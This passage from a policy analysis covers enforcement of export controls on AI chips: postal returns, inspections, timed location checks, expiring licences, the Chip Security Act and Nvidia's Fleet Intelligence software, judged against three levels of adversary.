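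For a large site, a visit costs less than having hundreds of chips returned by parcel. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers hire private auditors accredited by BIS. It estimates that about 70 site inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, at a cost of $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 a visit. An auditor who spent a minute on each chip could check 294 of them in about five hours, for a twentieth of the price of returning them.

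The 95 per cent figure probably depends on most chips being at large sites. If auditors visited sites in proportion to their number of chips, a site with 1,000 chips would have only about a one in three chance of a visit in six months. Visits therefore suit large holdings, with returns used for small and scattered ones. BIS would need to expand greatly to make these visits itself. It carries out about 1,500 checks a year on all kinds of goods, and Grunewald notes that it has only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

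Honest owners will sometimes fail the check. If 2 per cent of parcels arrive late for ordinary reasons, 29 requests have a 44 per cent chance of producing at least one late parcel even if nothing is missing from the fleet. A late parcel should lead to a request for a signed answer from the chip and, if necessary, a visit before anyone considers penalties.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip can stop answering location checks for many innocent reasons. A study of 1,056 Nvidia processors cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year, and CNAS estimated a failure rate of around 5 per cent in 2023. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, breakdowns alone would therefore silence between 45 and 500 a year. A whole site can also stop answering at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia terminated its contract in April, and a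 tenant who has to move out must switch off its machines and load them onto lorries, just as a smuggler would.

The verifier cannot tell these cases apart from a distance, so the rule for silence should not depend on the owner's explanation. It could work as follows, with periods that each regulator would need to adjust:

1. The registry lists every chip as running, in transit, in storage or retired. A chip in transit or storage has a date by which it must answer.
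2. If a chip misses that date, or a running chip is silent for seven days, the system automatically sends its owner a notice.
3. The owner has 48 hours to make the chip answer or post it to the nearest office.
4. If neither happens, an inspector visits, and the seller stops further deliveries until the visit is over.
5. If the owner cannot produce the chip, the owner has broken the terms of sale, wherever the chip may be.

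The last step matters most, because the regulator then does not have to prove that a chip reached China. It also requires owners to keep broken chips until the maker confirms that they no longer work. Otherwise, owners could account for any number of missing chips by claiming they broke.

BIS already treats a check it can't complete as a bad result. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), officers rate a post-shipment check "unverified" if they can't find the buyer or the goods, or if the buyer won't cooperate. Like a proven violation, that rating calls for follow-up, such as adding the buyer to a watch list.

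BIS did not always follow the rule. Of 642 such checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it left 99 open, and 23 of those never took place. Staff did not put 13 buyers with bad results on the watch list until the auditors arrived. The case system sent no reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether it was overdue. The next step should therefore start automatically when a silent chip misses its deadline.

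A deadline limits how long a diversion can go unnoticed, but it doesn't stop a diverted chip from working. Honest owners have to keep some records and handle a few parcels. If chips are diverted in transit, the deadline passes too late to save the shipment, so the seller should deliver a large order in parts and send each part only after the previous one has answered the check. A buyer who diverts the first part then doesn't receive the rest. This delays honest buyers unless they can install each part as it arrives.

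The follow-up inspection shows whether the chip is there. Avellar and Grunewald classify on-site inspection as invasive because an honest owner has to let strangers into a secure building. Some sites deliberately keep their machines off the internet, so inspections, perhaps every three months, have to replace the timed check there.

Of these tools, only an expiring licence stops a chip from computing. CNAS, which proposes a security module to enforce such licences, lists refusing to take part in a required verification as a reason to withhold renewal. If renewal requires passing a timed check, a chip in Shenzhen can't renew its licence through a relay in Penang. With a 90-day licence, a diverted chip would work for at most 8 per cent of an assumed three-year life.

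The licence can also hurt honest owners more than any other tool. Over three years, a fleet worth $230 million costs about $210,000 a day, so each day of wrongful shutdown wastes that much, in addition to any loss of customers. If chips tried to renew a 90-day licence every week, they could keep running through almost three months of failed attempts. Shortening the licence to seven days would cut the smuggler's use to less than 1 per cent of the chip's life, but a week-long fault in the renewal service would then stop every fleet in the world. O'Gara and colleagues add that licensing needs strong protection against tampering, possibly even by states.

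### A specification for each level

| Level | Checks | What counts as a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Declared internet address; GPS where reception is already good; two random returns a year | The address matches the declaration and both chips arrive | A question, then a visit; a false answer moves the holder to the covert level |
| Covert | Registry; weekly timed check with a signed answer; 29 random returns a year, or a visit that samples as many chips; a licence if the hardware supports one | The possible area excludes every forbidden country, the key is the right one, and the owner accounts for every requested chip | A second measurement within a day, a return within 48 hours, an unannounced visit; no deliveries meanwhile |
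| Open | All the covert checks, with the vacuum formula and several independent landmarks; a licence in tamper-proof hardware; inspectors on site | Every chip passes every check | The licence lapses by itself |

At the covert level, a chip does not pass if its answer is too slow to exclude a forbidden country. If honest chips often fail for this reason, the verifier should add a landmark near them and keep the time limit unchanged. Close to a border, even a good landmark may not be enough, so the specification should add a sealed satellite unit in the building or more frequent visits.

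The timed check at the covert level finds moved chips within a week, and the returns catch what it misses, such as a decoy with a copied key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar order, with timing for first detection, video for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports or odd readings. The returns work only if embassy staff can tell a genuine chip from a replica, so staff should make the chip sign a challenge, not just read its label.

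### One fleet at three levels

Suppose the company with 10,000 H100s considers selling 1,000 of them to a buyer in China. By the deterrence condition G < C + pL, it will comply if its gain (G) is less than the cost of the deception (C) plus the expected loss (pL). The Republic of Agora gives a hypothetical example in which an H100 sells on the black market for three times its retail price. At a retail price of $23,000, the company would gain $46,000 per chip, or $46 million in all. The multiple may be too high, but checks that deter the sale at that gain will also deter it at a smaller one.

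The values for the loss L are invented: $1 billion for a minimally adversarial company with a large lawful business, $50 million for a covert one with fewer assets within reach, and zero for an open adversary. I also assume that half of all detected diversions end in a penalty, which is probably generous. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

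| Holder | Checks | C | pL | Deterred from a gain of $46 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 2 returns a year | $0 | $95.0 million | Yes |
| Covert | 29 returns | $0 | $23.8 million | No |
| Covert | 299 returns | $0 | $25.0 million | No |
| Covert | 29 returns, and a missing chip always brings the penalty | $0 | $47.6 million | Barely |
| Covert | The same, plus a licence that requires a timed check | $20.5 million | $47.6 million | Yes |
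| Open | The same as the row above | $20.5 million | $0 | No |

Even one return a year would be enough for the minimally adversarial company, with an expected loss of $50 million. A timed check or a licence would add no protection, because the company already has no reason to cheat.

For the covert company, increasing the sample from 29 chips to 299 costs $54,000 and raises the company's expected loss by only $1.2 million, leaving it $21 million too small. Sampling already finds the diversion almost every time, but the penalty doesn't always follow, so the regulator gains far more by making the missing chip itself the offence and always imposing the penalty. A company abroad may ignore a fine, but a deposit that the seller keeps if a chip goes missing would be easier to collect. At 5 per cent interest, a $50 million deposit would cost an honest buyer $2.5 million a year, or $250 per chip.

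The licence helps by lowering a chip's resale value. If the company lets the licence lapse, the buyer gets a chip with 90 days of use. At the black-market price of $69,000 for three years, 90 days would be worth about $5,700, much less than the $23,000 the company paid. To sell a chip that keeps working, the company has to copy the chip's key. The $20.5 million in the table is the invented price used earlier for copying 1,000 keys.

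These results don't hold for the whole fleet. Selling all 10,000 chips would bring in $460 million, while copying the keys would cost about $200 million and penalties would add at most $50 million. On these figures, the certain penalty alone protects a holding of roughly 1,000 chips, and the licence raises this to about 1,900. A covert holder who wants 10,000 should have to put up a larger deposit or accept inspectors on site.

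Penalties cannot reach the open adversary, so to deter it, copying a key would have to cost more than $46,000 per chip, over twice the assumed price. A state that wants to train its own models may value the chip at more than the black market does. Nobody has published a test showing that today's chips are that hard to open. Until someone does, an exporter should not rely on a location check to justify shipping to an open adversary.

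### Too little security and too much

The worst mistake is to treat a covert holder as a minimal one. Suppose a covert company seems respectable, so the regulator asks it to return only two chips a year. After the company has sold a tenth of its chips, there is still an 81 per cent chance that it has both of the chips requested. It uses a relay to pass the address check, so if it can return both chips, the regulator records no violations that year, even though $23 million worth of chips are in China.

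The opposite mistake is less visible because it harms people who have done nothing wrong. If the regulator put 100 honest companies with similar fleets on licences, and a fault locked each of them out for one day a year, they would waste $21 million of hardware a year in total. Two returns from each company would have been enough to deter them, at a total variable cost of $40,000. CNAS made a similar distinction in 2023 when it proposed fewer inspections for trusted firms and perhaps none for purchases of eight chips or fewer. That exemption needs a limit per buyer and some attention to who is behind each buyer, because 1,250 orders of eight add up to 10,000 chips.

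The two costs give a rough rule for borderline cases. Moving a company with 10,000 chips up to the covert level might cost about $270,000 a year, counting one wrongful day of shutdown and 294 returns. If misjudging the company would mean losing 1,000 chips worth $23 million, the stricter treatment is worthwhile when the chance that it would divert them exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The real threshold is lower, because the $23 million covers only the chips' purchase price and not the harm the government fears from their use.

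Nobody knows what share of companies would divert their chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, counts allegations of diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, but courts have not yet tested most of them, and the total does not show how many owners were involved. A regulator could roughly estimate the share by applying the covert-level checks to a random sample of trusted companies for a year. If it examined 50 and found nothing wrong, the share of cheats among all trusted companies could still be as high as 6 per cent, five times the threshold.

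## How well current products and bills meet the three levels

In December 2026, a regulator who wanted to apply these specifications had one bill and one product to work with. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia had just announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neither has a stated adversary level, so a reader has to infer it from what a dishonest holder could still do.

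### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, his version required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms", such as periodic check-ins with a server, before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, manufacturers would also have to share credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards.

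The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, which means verifying the claim "not in country X".

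The text allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic audits at the chip's approved destination. Infobae, an Argentine news site, also lists systems in which the chip signals its position and sworn statements from companies. Some English reports call these statements "attestations", but people sign them, so they lack the cryptographic proof that a chip's attestation provides. Rehman reads the text as requiring only one mechanism, which Commerce would choose.

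Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the staged inspections alleged in the Super Micro case support the point. Commerce could fix this in its own rules, since the quoted definition does not prevent it from requiring unannounced visits.

Another phrase, which requires the mechanisms to use "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", may be harder to fix. Read strictly, it limits them to techniques that exist on the day the Act becomes law. Timed checks that use the keys already in AI chips could qualify, but the tamper-proof enclosures needed against an open adversary could not.

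The requirement also does little about chips that are already abroad. It applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, and a smuggler will not report either event. Commerce has up to a year to put the requirement into effect, though Rehman urges it to act much sooner. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, about 225,000 more would follow during a one-year wait.

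The Act now has a good chance of becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, Bloomberg) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching it to the annual defence bill on 3 December. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said this was the last approval the Act needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The leaders had not yet released the final text, but the same sources said the Act had changed very little.

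She describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The "or" might allow Commerce to accept inventory software alone, in which case a company could comply by filling in its own list.

### What the Georgetown study recommends

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen (September 2026), gives the most thorough advice on what Commerce should choose. It compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It recommends a central system of timed checks, with physical inspections to investigate the leads the system produces. It rates timed checks as more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and more robust than inventory tools, video inspections and having chips returned by post.

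According to the study, timed checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better as companies deploy more chips. Press accounts have simplified this finding. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the study found timed checks the cheapest option. A sworn statement would cost less than timed checks or inspections, but it would prove almost nothing. CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial".

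The researchers expect location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but they think the shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. One is that even in the best conditions, a timed check could hardly locate a chip to better than about 20 kilometres, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*. By the fibre formula, 20 kilometres adds only a fifth of a millisecond to the round trip. So timing can support a claim that a chip is outside a given country or, away from borders, inside one, but it cannot prove that the chip is at its registered address.

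CSET ranks postal returns below timed checks, but Avellar and Grunewald rate both as highly effective. A regulator does not have to settle this disagreement, because the covert specification already combines timed checks with returns or visits.

CSET also proposes that a single body keep a record of where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would close the gap that the Super Micro case exposed, where two of the defendants worked for the manufacturer. CSET's proposed timetable is riskier. Companies would first choose their own method, and BIS could impose one after a testing period. The testing period would produce useful evidence, but while it lasted a covert holder could choose whichever method is easiest to fool.

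### What Nvidia's software measures

Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence to help data-centre operators keep their machines running well. It tracks power use, temperature, workload and faults. The location feature infers a country or region from the delay in messages between the processors and Nvidia's servers, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025), which relays Reuters' reporting.

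Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a page of technical documentation, lists what the service can report about each machine, including serial numbers, internet addresses, country, city and coordinates. The page does not explain how the service obtains the coordinates. If it looks them up from the internet address, a rented relay would be enough to falsify them.

The software also uses attestation to check the processor's integrity once a day or on request. Nvidia said in May 2026 that this works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper chips, which include the H100s in many smuggling cases, can appear in the inventory without that check.

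The documentation for the newer chips shows that each signed result includes a fresh random number, but not that anyone times that exchange. The check needs to time the chip's own answer, because if the service times only the program's messages, the program could run on a computer in Penang and get the signatures from a chip in Shenzhen.

### What the customer can switch off or change

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. According to Nvidia's manual, *Usage*, an operator can stop the program or withdraw a machine from the service, after which the machine sends no data until someone enrols it again. Nvidia may restrict this for the companies that now have to use the software, but the manual describes no such restriction.

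A customer could also alter the program, since it runs on the customer's own server and Nvidia publishes the source code. Publishing the code is sensible because it lets customers see exactly what the program collects. But the integrity check, as Nvidia describes it, covers the processor and not the program that reports on it. The program also supplies the name of the machine's site (Nvidia's *Inventory*), so that name is only the customer's claim.

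Withdrawing a machine leaves a trace. The service records when each machine last reported, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, and the inventory report gives the date a machine left. A verifier could apply a rule for silent devices to these records. But the service has no record of a chip that its owner never enrolled, so the verifier also needs Nvidia's sales figures.

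Customers can give auditors an inventory report signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Reports* says the signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the locations are correct. Customers can filter a report by site, group or date before downloading it, and the documentation describes the signed version as a download of the same report. A company might therefore obtain a valid signature on a list that leaves out one of its buildings. BIS should get the complete list directly from Nvidia and compare it with the number of chips sold.

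### Who has to install it

In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes them as "certain cloud infrastructure providers". Nvidia also says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no starting date.

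The requirement gives Nvidia some leverage over cloud companies that depend on it for their next order. Their loss L is already large, and the software can raise p, the chance of discovery. But smugglers do not have to be cloud companies. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that buyers had used research initiatives and shell companies to move restricted processors into China. Shell companies belong to the covert level, and the announcement does not mention them.

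The software also covers relatively few processors. Nvidia says it covers 100,000, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years.

### Is a tracking requirement feasible?

Supporters of the Act base their case on BIS's inability to track chips after export. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that China is trying to get around the controls. The American Security Fund also supports the Act in its paper with GeoComply, which would have a product to sell if the Act passed.

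The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). "New" and "untested" are fair if they refer to large-scale use, since the published trials on AI chips were small and included no attempts to cheat.

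The word "infeasible" is harder to defend. Infobae reports that three months before the letter, Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that its software could show which country a chip was in. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could do what it asks. He has an interest in saying so, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked. But Nvidia's decision to require customers to use the software for location audits suggests that it considers the basic method workable. The industry has much better grounds for caution about whether the method can withstand a dishonest chip holder.

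### How much diversion is there?

Nvidia also doubts that the problem is large. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. A C4ADS investigation gives this some support, having traced only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025.

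El Español cites a far larger figure from Reuters, which reported that a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed may have helped send at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Investigators have not proved this. If it is true, the total is more than three times the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from lawful sales of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, although the alleged shipments took place over a longer period.

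The alleged total is about 560 times what C4ADS traced, and that gap is a reason to want a location check. The highest published cost for a landmark network is $12.5 million a year, about the price of 540 H100s at $23,000 each. If Nvidia is right, a few years of checks would show it at a modest cost. Nvidia's comparison with China's total capacity is relevant to whether the export controls are worth enforcing, but not to how well a location check works.

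### Back doors, privacy and remote use

Chinese regulators have reportedly asked Nvidia whether location verification could be used to monitor its customers. Nvidia denied that its chips have any hidden access. Customers can check part of this denial by reading the verification program's source code, but that code doesn't show what the firmware inside the chip does.

Customers elsewhere may have similar worries, because Fleet Intelligence sends an American company data on workload, faults and power use as well as location. This data can show how busy a competitor's machines are. A timed check needs only a signed answer, so Commerce could ease these worries by accepting a separate program that sends nothing else.

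A more basic criticism is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The criticism is right about the limits of location data, and the government is addressing remote use through separate rules. In November 2026, Commerce took a first step towards stopping Chinese companies from using large clusters abroad.

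Those rules make it harder for a location check to deter smuggling. For a Chinese company, renting chips in another country has often been the best lawful alternative to smuggling. If the new rules end such rentals, the gain G rises, and a check that used to deter the company may no longer do so.

### The level each scheme reaches

The judgements below apply the condition G < C + pL and the specification for each level. They assume that the final Act resembles the committee's version.

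| Scheme | Plausible level | Fact that would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence as an option | Minimal, and only for holders who volunteer | A condition in every sales contract that buyers keep it running |
| Fleet Intelligence as a requirement for foreign cloud companies | Minimal | Proof that the service times the chip's own signed answer, with results sent to BIS |
| The Act, met by sworn statements or announced audits | Minimal | A Commerce rule requiring surprise visits that sample serial numbers |
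| The Act, met by timed checks and inspections | Covert, except near forbidden countries | Evidence that a holder can copy keys cheaply, which would lower the level |
| Foster's proposed operating licence | Covert, and possibly open | Independent tests showing that copying a key costs more than a smuggled chip is worth |

Even with timed checks and inspections, the Act would meet the covert level only for moderate holdings, for the same reason as with the fleet of 10,000 H100s.

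The Act cannot meet the open level because it would only show where chips are. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This resembles CNAS's expiring licence.

Nvidia is likely to oppose an expiring licence. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports. An expiring licence differs from a secret back door because its designers can publish how it works. The chip also stops by itself when nobody renews the licence, so there is no shutdown command for a hacker to steal. But every chip would have the same licence check, and a flaw in it could let a state run smuggled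 chips without a licence or stop honest owners from renewing theirs.
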